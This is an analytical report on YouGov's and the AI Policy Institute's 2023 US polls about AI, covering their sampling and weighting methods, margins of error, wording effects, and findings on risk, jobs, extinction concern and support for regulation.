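# YouGov's US polls on AI, July to September 2023

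## The surveys, the events around them, and how YouGov polls

Between July and September 2023, YouGov, a British company that polls people online, ran at least five surveys of Americans about artificial intelligence. It published three of its own and ran two for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank that advocates caution on AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters turned both texts into survey questions within weeks. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue updated until January 2024, counts 45 high-quality surveys, most of them from 2023.

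### Three events in Washington

On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test systems before release, with outside help, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that a thief could use to run it. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, to mark AI-made content, to publish what their systems can and cannot do, to study harms such as bias, and to apply AI to large social problems. No statute enforced these commitments. The White House said it would prepare an executive order and seek legislation, so any rules with penalties were still up to Congress. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), from a rival polling company, appeared five days after the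 announcement and measured support for such promises.

Four days after the commitments, on 25 July, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, asked for international coordination and much more safety research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called for a regulatory agency and for systems that broke the rules to be taken off the market. The senators in charge, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law in September, and it was still only an outline at the end of that month.

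Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held his first AI Insight Forum behind closed doors on 13 September. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. More than 60 senators attended. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account they all raised their hands. The forum left the question of what that role should be to later meetings and to bills that had not yet been written.

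### The surveys and their dates

Two of the results files, *AI and Jobs* (2023) and *AI Technologies* (2023), are YouGov's own. A YouGov article reports part of *AI Technologies* together with another survey, fielded a week later, on worries about particular uses of AI.

Two other YouGov polls from these months touched on AI. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, commissioned the *CGO Tech Poll* (2023), which covers hopes and fears about AI, and its regulation, among many questions on social media. Its tables give a sample of 1,000. The weekly poll by The Economist/YouGov (2023) for 22 to 25 July mentions AI in two questions on the Hollywood strikes, as one of the issues on which writers and actors had failed to agree with the studios. Those questions measure sympathy for strikers far more than opinion about AI. The previous week's poll by The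 Economist/YouGov (2023) covered inflation, Ukraine and the Women's World Cup, but not AI. On 14 July, YouGov (2023) asked 8,456 adults about the actors' strike without mentioning AI.

| Survey | In the field, 2023 | Population | Sample | Margin (points) | Sponsor | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov, first poll | 18–21 July | Voters | 1,001 | ±3.3 | AIPI | 9 and 11 August |
| AI and Jobs | 20–28 July | Adult citizens | 2,000 | ±2.7 | YouGov | — |
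| Economist/YouGov (two strike questions) | 22–25 July | Adult citizens | 1,500 | ±2.8 | The Economist | — |
| CGO Tech Poll | 8–16 August | Adults | 1,000 | ±3.44 | Center for Growth and Opportunity | — |
| AI Technologies | 14–20 August | Adult citizens | 1,000 | ±3.6 | YouGov | — |
| Concerns about AI | 21–27 August | Adult citizens | 1,000 | about ±4 | YouGov | — |
| AIPI/YouGov, second poll | 2–6 September | Voters | 1,118 | at least ±2.9 (calculated) | AIPI | 13 and 19 September |

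A dash means the results list field dates but no release date. The margin of error for the second AIPI poll assumes a simple random sample of that size. Weighting, explained below, increases it.

The first AIPI poll closed on the day of the White House ceremony, so its respondents gave most or all of their answers before they could have heard of the commitments. Its numbers on trust in AI executives therefore don't measure reaction to those commitments. The jobs survey began the day before the ceremony and ended three days after the hearing, but YouGov doesn't break down the answers by day, so the published results can't show whether either event moved opinion. The August surveys took place during the congressional recess, well away from all three events.

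The second AIPI poll finished fieldwork a week before Schumer's forum, so what happened there could not have affected the answers. AIPI released the first results on the day the forum met, and it probably chose that date because of the forum, given what it had announced about its purposes a month earlier.

### The sponsor

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* was both the group's founding announcement and its first poll release. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had earlier co-founded Reserve, a financial services company for countries with high inflation. In the announcement, AIPI argued that most people working on AI either have a stake in advancing it or are academics, and that the field lacks an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues". AIPI planned to fill that role, using polling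 to establish itself with lawmakers as an authority on AI safety, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also planned to analyze proposals from politicians including Schumer and Blumenthal.

AIPI is not a neutral sponsor, because it describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation.

That does not make the numbers false. YouGov did the interviewing, and AIPI published the July poll's toplines and crosstabs (tables of answers for the whole sample and for subgroups such as party or age), so anyone can check the press release against them. A sponsor influences a poll earlier, through the choice of questions, their wording, and whatever respondents read just before they answer. AI Impacts marks eleven of the 24 items it lists from the July poll as following "brief arguments". It credits the second poll's fieldwork to YouGov Blue,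 the YouGov unit that works for Democratic and progressive clients.

Sponsors can lean the other way too. The Center for Growth and Opportunity describes its research as reclaiming a sense of optimism, so where its poll and AIPI's both find support for regulation, one sponsor's leaning is a poor explanation.

### From a panel to a percentage

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys and who earn points for doing so, rather than contacting random telephone numbers or addresses. The panel is not representative of the country, so YouGov has to build a representative sample from it.

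YouGov's method starts with sample matching. For the surveys it published itself, YouGov drew a random sample from the 2019 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. The sample was stratified so that each combination of gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration got its proper share. YouGov uses the people in this sample only as profiles and does not contact them. If the sample includes a 34-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas who has a college degree and is registered to vote, YouGov looks for the panel member who most resembles her and uses that person's answers in place of hers. More people may take a survey than end up in its results. AI Impacts records that 2,387 people answered a 2018 survey YouGov ran for GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, and that matching cut them to 2,000.

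The match is never perfect, so YouGov then weights the sample, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until it fits the population on chosen traits. These include most of the traits used in matching, plus party identification and both turnout and vote in the 2020 presidential election. For party, YouGov uses the last answer each panelist gave before 15 March 2022 and weights to an estimated 33% Democratic and 28% Republican. It deliberately uses the old answer because people change the party they report as the news changes, and a fixed baseline keeps these short-term shifts from altering the sample's make-up.

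YouGov's jobs survey shows how much weighting can change each respondent's influence on the results. Only 273 of its 2,000 respondents, under 14%, were younger than 30. That group makes up 21% of the weighted sample in the Economist/YouGov poll from the same days, which has the same target population. Each young respondent in the jobs survey must therefore have counted for about one and a half people on average. Individual weights ran from 0.139 to 6.513, so the most heavily weighted respondent affected the totals as much as about 47 respondents with the lowest weight.

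The method assumes that panel members hold, on average, the same views on a question as other people of the same age, race, schooling, region and voting record. This is reasonable for elections, because past votes predict future votes so well, but less so for AI. People who answer internet surveys for points are probably more comfortable with computers than others of their age and schooling, and none of the weighting traits corrects for that. It is hard to say whether this makes them more favorable toward AI or more wary of it.

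The AIPI poll used a similar method. EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023) lists gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region among the poll's weighting traits, with targets from the Census Bureau. However, the poll covers voters rather than all adult citizens, and this difference alone may explain a gap of a few points between an AIPI figure and one of YouGov's own.

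### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would put 95% of results. The published margins for YouGov's own surveys follow from this formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) × √(1+s²)

Here n is the sample size and p is the share of people who gave a certain answer. The first root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true share. In a bell curve, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard errors of the center. Pollsters set p to 0.5, where p(1−p) is largest, so that one margin of error covers every question in the survey.

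The last factor accounts for the precision lost to weighting, where s is the standard deviation of the weights. The weights average 1, so they sum to n, and their squares sum to n(1+s²). A standard approximation, introduced by the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the square of the first sum by the second to get an effective sample size of n/(1+s²). A poll with uneven weights therefore has about the same sampling error as a smaller poll with equal weights.

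For the survey of 14 to 20 August, YouGov reports 1,000 respondents and s = 0.599. The first part of the formula gives 3.1 points, and multiplying by the weighting factor of 1.17 gives the published margin of error, 3.6 points. The effective sample is 736 respondents. The jobs survey had 2,000 respondents and s = 0.708, so its margin of error is 2.2 × 1.23, or 2.7 points, and its effective sample is about 1,330.

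These margins apply only to questions that everyone answered. In the jobs survey, YouGov asked only the 1,045 respondents with jobs about their own work, and for them the same formula gives a margin of 3.7 points instead of 2.7. For the 273 respondents under 30, it gives about 7 points. In the August survey, each person judged the morality of ten uses of AI chosen at random from twenty, so roughly 500 people judged each use and the margin is about 5 points.

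Comparisons between polls need a still larger margin of error, because chance affects both figures. In two August surveys a week apart, YouGov asked what effect AI would have on society. AI Impacts gives the share with a positive answer as 20% in the first and 15% in the second. For shares of that size, and with similar weights, chance accounts for differences of up to about 3.9 points, so the five-point drop is slightly too large to explain that way. National opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in the last week of August. The questionnaire is a more likely explanation, because respondents to the first survey had just defined AI in their own words and picked the kind of AI that came to mind. Both of YouGov's results files also list questions as "not reported", 42 in the jobs survey and 62 in the first August one, so we only partly know what respondents had been thinking about just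 before the AI questions.

### What the margin leaves out

The margin-of-error formula covers only chance error and assumes a random sample, but YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Its margins therefore show how much results would vary by chance if matching and weighting had removed every other difference between the panel and the public.

The usual alternative to an opt-in panel is one that the pollster recruits at random. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 adults about AI from 31 July to 6 August 2023, using a panel recruited from a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every adult in the country had a chance of selection. In a 2020 comparison of several online sources, Pew classed 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources as bogus, compared with about 1% from panels recruited by address. The bogus respondents tended to pick the positive answer whatever the question, rather than clicking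 at random. In 2024 Pew described an opt-in poll in which 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Errors of this size cannot produce a majority of 70%, but they can make a small percentage unreliable. In the jobs survey, 2% of respondents told YouGov that they had lost a job, hours or pay to AI. That figure may be right, but a handful of careless respondents could also produce it, so it is not a sound basis for estimating AI unemployment.

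There is still a decent case for opt-in panels. They are fast and cheap, which let YouGov run several AI surveys in one summer. Random samples have lost much of their advantage, because so few people now answer pollsters' calls that those polls depend on weighting too. Opt-in samples also vary greatly in quality. When Pew tested nine of them against known facts in 2016, the most accurate came from the vendor with the most elaborate matching and weighting. YouGov later said it was that vendor. When a pollster repeats a question on the same panel, the trend deserves more confidence than any single result, because a steady bias largely cancels out when the results are compared. YouGov repeated a question about a six-month pause in this way in April, June and August.

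Wording is the other large source of error outside the margin. One problem is the forced choice, a question with no "not sure" or neutral answer, so people without an opinion have to give one. In AIPI's September poll, 71% preferred caution and 29% preferred to avoid too much of it, which leaves nobody undecided. Another problem is acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. This particularly affects AIPI's July poll. The items that AI Impacts lists from that poll include four plain agree-or-disagree statements: that a stop or a marked slowdown in AI progress would be good, that the respondent feels afraid of AI, that tech executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate", and that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. "Agree" is the worried answer to all four, so acquiescence bias pushes all four results toward worry, as would any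 bogus respondents of the kind Pew described.

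## What Americans said about the dangers of AI

### What people had in mind

The polls asked about "AI", and people pictured very different things. In the survey of 14 to 20 August, YouGov asked respondents to pick from a list the type of AI that had first come to mind. "Robotic automation systems" came first with 20%, followed by text generation tools, the category that includes ChatGPT, with 13%. Customer support chatbots got 10% and virtual assistants 9%, while 18% weren't sure. Only 5% of people aged 65 and over thought first of text generators, the systems that senators were discussing that summer.

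When YouGov next asked about AI's effects on society, 20% of respondents expected mainly positive effects, 37% mainly negative ones and 27% an equal mix, while 15% were unsure. The same respondents rated ten specific kinds of AI, and each drew a larger positive share than AI as a whole. Translation tools did best by far, at 50% positive and 13% negative. Text generators split evenly at 28% each, and robots nearly so, at 30% positive and 28% negative. Only self-driving cars (39%) and customer support chatbots (38%) drew at least as large a negative share as AI in general. Respondents were also more likely to say AI was making their own lives easier (30%) than harder (17%). When judging AI as a whole, people seem to have been reacting to something beyond the listed tools, perhaps news coverage or a sense of where the technology was heading.

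Half of Republicans expected AI to have mainly negative effects, compared with 29% of Democrats. This 21-point gap is larger than the roughly 9 points that chance could explain, given that 332 Democrats and 267 Republicans answered. Another 29% of Democrats expected mainly positive effects.

A few days before that survey began, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) had announced that the vast majority of voters "of all political affiliations" were concerned about AI's risks. In its poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans saw a possible threat to human existence. Its director, Daniel Colson, spoke of "a broad consensus among Americans", but he meant that they agreed policymakers should decide AI's path. They could still disagree about its effects. The polls also asked different questions. AIPI's percentages include everyone with at least some concern about one extreme outcome,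 while YouGov asked people to weigh good against bad. A third of Democrats chose the equal mix, compared with a fifth of Republicans. A Democrat who was somewhat concerned about extinction but hopeful about medicine could therefore count as concerned in AIPI's poll without giving a negative answer in YouGov's.

### A week's difference in August

YouGov put the question about society to a fresh sample of 1,000 people on 21 to 27 August. AI Impacts records 40% negative answers in that survey, up from 37%, and 15% positive ones, down from 20%. The margin of error for a difference between two separate polls is

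margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂) × √(1+s²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ the two sample sizes, and the last factor is the usual correction for weighting, about 1.17 if both surveys had similar weights. For the negative answers, shares of 0.37 and 0.40 give a margin of 5.0 points, so chance easily accounts for a rise of three. For the positive answers the margin is 3.9 points and the fall was five.

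That fall is statistically significant by the usual test, but rounding may exaggerate it. The 20% is the sum of two rounded figures, 4% and 16%, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 21%. If the 15% was calculated the same way, the real fall could be as small as three points. Question order may explain the rest, since respondents in the first survey had just picked a specific type of AI, and they thought better of specific types than of AI in general.

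According to AI Impacts, YouGov found 29% positive and 35% negative in June, when the middle answer was "neither". The August surveys instead offered "equally positive and negative", which is easier to choose for someone who sees a lot of both. Because the answer options changed, the drop from 29% to 20% positive is weak evidence that Americans came to view AI less favorably over the summer. The negative share stayed between 35% and 40% throughout.

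### Deepfakes, propaganda and privacy

In the late August survey, YouGov also asked respondents how concerned they were, "if at all", about the possibility of each of fifteen results of AI. Statista's *Concerns among adults in the United States about spread of artificial intelligence* (2023) gives this wording and dates YouGov's release to 13 September, the day of Schumer's forum. At least two-thirds of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about each one. The items describe bad things in negative terms ("misleading" deepfakes, the "erosion" of privacy), and few people will say that the erosion of their privacy doesn't concern them, so the order of the concerns is more informative than their level.

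YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April that year, covered the same worries, so the results can be compared for the eight that YouGov reported in 2023.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, August 2023 | Very concerned, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 60% | 63% |
| Political propaganda | 55% | 56% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 54% |
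| Manipulation of human behavior | 53% | 53% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 50% | 52% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 50% | 45% |
| Worse mental health problems | 37% | 43% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 37% |

The figures barely moved in more than two and a half years, while AI changed a great deal. Each person in 2026 saw only ten of the fifteen items, so the margin of error for a change between the polls is about six points. Only the rise on mental health comes close to that.

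Human extinction is not among the worries YouGov reported from August 2023, and AI Impacts gives no figure on it for that survey. The 2026 list also has fifteen items and omits extinction, which YouGov asked about separately. YouGov (2023) asked about extinction on 20 November, with the same answer scale as in August, so a rough comparison is possible. In November, 18% were very concerned about extinction, half the share who were very concerned about mental health or bias in August. AIPI's July poll gave a similar result. Of the seven risks it offered, voters were most concerned about AI "being used to hack your personal data", at 81%.

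The mid-August survey asked Americans about twenty uses of AI. Majorities said five of them were never morally acceptable: creating deepfakes in journalism (63%), impersonating another person's voice or appearance (59%), creating persuasive political propaganda (57%), genetically engineering human embryos (55%) and determining college admissions (54%). Monitoring citizens for signs of dissent and helping judges to deliver verdicts came next, at 49% each.

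Most people would probably object to forgery, impersonation and propaganda even without AI, so those answers are weak evidence of what they think about the technology. The answers on admissions and verdicts are better evidence, because both are legitimate tasks that people would rather leave to humans. The choice of verb can also make a large difference. While 54% ruled out AI to "determine" college admissions, only 32% ruled it out to "evaluate" job applications. Universities and employers are different, but AI that "determines" admissions makes the decision, whereas a human can still decide after AI "evaluates" an application. The most widely accepted use was detecting and reporting illegal content online, which 68% accepted always or sometimes. Half accepted AI that simulates conversation for lonely people, and 59% accepted it for matching people on dating apps.

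### Jobs

In the survey of 20 to 28 July, YouGov found that 41% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, while 13% expected more jobs, 25% expected no effect, and 20% weren't sure. Fewer were worried about themselves. 35% were very or somewhat concerned that they would lose their job, hours or pay to AI, and 60% were not. Most were judging from little experience, since 55% never used AI tools at work and only 20% used them at least weekly.

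Workers aged 45 to 64 were the most pessimistic about their industries, but they were less concerned about their own positions than workers under 30. In the older group, 47% expected fewer jobs in their industry and 6% expected more, compared with 38% and 24% of the younger group. But only 27% of the older group were concerned about their own position, compared with 45% of the younger group. One possible reason is that a worker of 60 may retire before a slow decline arrives. Younger workers were also far more likely to use AI at work (33% never did, compared with 70% of those aged 45 to 64), so they had more chance to see what it could do.

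Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be concerned about their own jobs (43% to 29%), but Republicans were gloomier about AI's effects on society. This makes it hard to describe either party as simply more afraid of AI.

Personal concern has hardly changed since. YouGov (2025) reports 35% for March 2024, 34% for August 2024 and 35% for June 2025, and it was 36% in the spring 2026 survey. Over the same period, the share of workers who never used AI on the job fell from 55% to 39%. People's expectations about jobs in their own industries varied much more, so a single poll result on that question deserves little weight. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 41% in July 2023 to 48% in August 2024, fell to 31% in June 2025, and was back at 41% in spring 2026.

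### AIPI's 76% and 86%

In August, AIPI announced that 76% of voters "believe" AI might one day endanger humanity's survival. The question measured concern rather than belief. According to AI Impacts, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. The 76% is the sum of the first three groups. Without those who were somewhat concerned, it is 43%.

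Leaving out "somewhat concerned" altogether would be unfair, since YouGov counts it too. But YouGov's scale has two levels of concern (very and somewhat) and two of unconcern (not very and not at all), while the AIPI scale, as AI Impacts lists it, has three levels of concern and one of unconcern. On the AIPI scale, a voter who thought the danger remote but not zero could only choose "somewhat".

The size of this effect can be estimated from a YouGov poll on 3 April 2023, which asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In response, 19% said very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very and 17% not at all, while 13% were not sure. YouGov counted the first two groups, 46% in total, as concerned. If the "not very" group had had to choose "somewhat" instead, the total would have been 69%. That would close most of the gap with AIPI's 76% without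 any change of opinion.

Asked whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 28% of voters answered extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. The first three add up to 86%. Without the "somewhat likely" answers, the total is still a majority, at 53%. "Catastrophic event" is also a much broader phrase than the end of the human race, and could cover a plane crash or a failed power grid.

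AIPI's release gives this result as 86% in its list of findings but 83% in its opening sentence. Rounding can't explain the 3-point difference, because the sum of three rounded figures is off by at most 1.5 points. The 86% matches the published answers, so it is the figure to use.

News outlets gave the 76% figure without the breakdown. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that voters of both parties "thought" AI could eventually threaten human existence, and *Poll* (2023), from the Miami radio station WIOD, described them as "saying they believe" it. Both reports presented even mild concern about a possibility as a belief.

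AIPI also reported that 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement from May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 11% disagreed. YouGov had put the same statement to 2,000 people in early June, when 55% agreed and 18% disagreed, according to AI Impacts. YouGov ran both polls on the same panel, about six weeks apart, and chance would explain a gap of only about four points. AIPI's poll covered voters and the June poll covered all adult citizens, which might account for some of the gap. The surrounding questions are a likelier cause, since AIPI's questionnaire dealt heavily with danger.

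### Concerned or excited

AIPI's most repeated finding was that 62% of voters were "primarily concerned" about AI and 21% were "primarily excited". Another 16% were neutral. WIOD describes the 62% as "mostly or somewhat concerned", so AIPI's "primarily concerned" group included people who were only somewhat concerned.

YouGov's results can be compared with those of a Pew Research Center survey from early August, which used a randomly recruited panel. Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 36% felt both equally.

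Concern is ten points lower in Pew's poll than in AIPI's, and the answer options are a more convincing explanation than the sponsor. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", while AIPI's middle answer was neutral. Somebody with strong mixed feelings would probably have picked a side in AIPI's poll rather than answer that they were neutral. Pew also asked about the increased use of AI "in daily life", while AIPI's question was about the growth of AI, according to EMARKETER.

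Leaving out the middle answers removes part of this difference. Of the people who took a side, 75% were concerned in the poll by AIPI, an advocacy group, and 84% in Pew's, which used a random sample. AIPI did not invent the public's unease, whatever it did elsewhere in its questionnaire. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported AIPI's result in nearly the same terms as Pew, and the description holds for both polls.

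Pew's series also shows a clear change over time, which the summer's YouGov polls could not. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52%. During that last interval, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by only seven points, and concern rose among people who had heard a little as well as those who had heard a lot. The jump came before or during the summer of 2023, so most of the shift had probably happened by the time YouGov ran its surveys.

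### Concern about extinction since 2023

YouGov has asked its extinction question many times, and it used the first repeat to test the question itself. In the poll of 3 April 2023, it had asked about a pause in AI development just before the extinction question, quoting a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics pointed out that this might frighten people. Within days YouGov polled another 1,000 people, moved the pause question to the end, and asked about AI alongside eight other threats. It also let respondents first say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did, and asked only the rest how concerned they were. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

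So that number did not depend on the preceding question. But other results in the poll are reasons to interpret it cautiously. AI came fifth among the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). And when YouGov asked early in the poll about the end of the human race from any cause, only 43% were concerned, fewer than for several of the specific causes. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons is worried about extinction. People are more likely to express concern when a question names a vivid cause, as questions about AI do.

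Younger Americans were more likely to worry about AI ending humanity, with 60% of those under 30 at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Pew found the opposite pattern when it asked about AI in daily life, with 61% of the oldest group and 42% of the youngest more concerned than excited.

| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
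| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The fall between April and November 2023 is about as large as chance alone would produce, but the later dip is real. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the 36% figure from late 2024, and YouGov found 37% in March 2025 before concern rebounded to 43% that June. By spring 2026, concern was within a percentage point of its starting level.

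Polls that worded the question differently got very different results. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction, and 16% included robots or AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, close to AIPI's earlier 76%. The results differ partly because people can be "concerned about the possibility" of extinction either because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. Answers also varied widely when polls asked for a probability. According to AI Impacts, the median answer in 2023 was 1% over the next hundred years in a poll by the research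 firm Public First, and 15% by 2100 in one by the think tank Rethink Priorities.

The share of Americans who worry about AI ending humanity has stayed steady in YouGov's series, but the makeup of that group has changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. The parties have shifted in a similar way on AI's risks in general. Republicans were more pessimistic than Democrats in August 2023, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

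## Support for regulation, slowing down and a pause

Most Americans wanted the government to regulate AI more, but the size of the majority depended heavily on what exactly the pollster asked.

### From regulation in general to particular rules

In its survey of 21 to 27 August, YouGov asked whether AI should be more or less regulated. According to AI Impacts, 52% wanted much more regulation and 26% wanted somewhat more, a total of 78%. Another 6% wanted no change and 3% wanted less, which leaves 13% unsure. AIPI's July poll asked voters about a federal agency to regulate AI, and 56% supported the idea and 14% opposed it. The Hill reports that 30% were unsure. In its July jobs survey, YouGov asked whether the government should "regulate the use of AI in the workplace". Half said yes, 21% said no and 29% weren't sure.

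Support was 28 points lower on the workplace question than on the general one, and the share who were unsure more than doubled. One reason is that the general question only measured whether people wanted more or less regulation. Someone who wants a ban on deepfakes and someone who wants protection for workers can both answer "more", and because the United States had hardly any federal law specific to AI in 2023, even a light rule would count as more. An Ipsos poll from April, which AI Impacts also lists, suggests that many people had light regulation in mind. Only 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49% wanted a minor one and 13% none.

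The answer options also differ. People with a slight leaning could choose "somewhat more", but the workplace question had no mild version of yes, so they may have picked "not sure" there. Doubts about government probably also reduced support for an agency. According to AI Impacts, 76% of registered voters told Fox News in April that federal regulation of AI was very or somewhat important, but 59% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to do it properly.

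Narrower proposals can get more support than general ones. YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports that 58% of Americans wanted more regulation of the technology industry, with 14% unsure. In the same survey, 86% supported making companies let users delete their personal data, with 8% unsure, and 61% supported regulating microtargeting in political advertising (aiming different ads at small groups of voters), with 25% unsure. Both rules are specific, but far more people know what it means to delete their data, so uncertainty seems to depend more on whether people understand a rule than on how narrow it is.

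Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, polled 2,444 adults for Rethink Priorities and asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. They estimate that 70% were in favor, 21% against and only 9% undecided, perhaps because the familiar comparison helped people picture the agency. However, Monmouth University used nearly the same wording in a telephone poll in January 2023 and found 55% in favor and 41% against. Only 4% took no side in that poll, and telephone interviewers usually accept "don't know" without offering it. This is a reason not to assume that people who answer "not sure" lean toward support, although the three months of news between the two polls may also have changed some minds.

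In the jobs survey, 62% of Democrats wanted workplace regulation, compared with 48% of Republicans and 41% of independents. Independents were no more opposed than Republicans (22% and 24%), but 37% of them were unsure, compared with 28% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats. People 65 and over were also less certain than those under 30, with 45% in favor and 36% unsure. The younger group was both more supportive (54%) and more opposed (26%).

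### The proposals AIPI tested

On 11 August, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published results on particular policies from its July poll. Two AIPI releases in September, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* and *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, cover the second poll, for which AIPI gives a margin of error of ±3.2 points.

| Proposal | Poll | For | Against | Arguments before the question |
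|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of origin on AI-generated images | July | 76% | 9% | Yes |
| Proof of safety before release | July | 65% | 11% | Yes |
| Licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits | July | 64% | 13% | Yes |
| International regulation of military AI | July | 60% | 17% | Yes |
| Regulation of the supply chain for specialized chips | July | 56% | 18% | Yes |
| Disclosure of AI use in political ads | September | 77% | 10% | — |
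| Company liability for harm | September | 73% | 11% | — |
| Government regulators on company boards | September | 66% | — | — |
| A government-created body to audit AI | September | 64% | 14% | — |
| Open-sourcing powerful models | September | 23% | 47% | Yes |

A dash means that neither AIPI's releases nor AI Impacts' catalogue gives the information.

AI Impacts notes that voters read "brief arguments" before answering all five July questions in the table and the one on open-sourcing. It does not say how balanced those arguments were. One July proposal was that all advanced models should be "required to demonstrate safety before they are released". Few voters had thought about such a rule before, so some explanation was reasonable, but a sponsor that supports the rule chose what the explanation contained.

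The best check is an Ipsos poll from April, which had no such sponsor. It found 74% in favor of "requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certifications" and 12% against. That is more support than AIPI found for licenses in July, and AI Impacts does not mark the Ipsos question as following any arguments. Ipsos also found 69% support for an oversight body dedicated to AI, compared with AIPI's 64% for an auditing body. The questions are not identical, and a certification sounds milder than a license, but AIPI's majorities on these two policies don't seem to depend on its arguments.

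The licensing question has a different weakness, because it combined three requirements. A voter who wanted independent audits but thought licenses would protect large companies from competition couldn't express both views. The 64% figure measures support for the package, so it's unclear how many voters wanted licenses, the part that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put into their September outline.

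The most popular proposals were labels on images and notices on political ads, which were also the easiest for voters to picture. Support for regulating the chip supply chain was 20 points lower, and about a quarter of voters took no side. Liability is also easy to understand, since people already expect companies to pay for the damage their products do. The question did not settle whether a developer should pay when someone else misuses its model, which lawyers dispute.

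In September AIPI also asked voters to choose between goals. Voters thought it more important to keep AI away from bad actors than to provide its benefits to everyone, by 65% to 22%. They also preferred focusing on powerful unknown threats over weaker known ones, by 46% to 22%. The second result is hard to interpret because the threats differed in power as well as in whether they were known, so a voter could have chosen the unknown threats simply because they were described as powerful.

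The result on open-sourcing needs the most caution. Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, so that anyone can run it or train it further. AIPI notes that most respondents probably didn't know the term "weights" and that it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision". The simplified question asked about "powerful AI models", and the word "powerful" suggests danger. Even with this wording, opponents fell short of a majority, and 30% of voters took no side. Opponents did outnumber supporters two to one, as AIPI's release said, but many of them were probably reacting to the word "powerful" and to the arguments they had just read.

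### Do 72% want to slow AI down?

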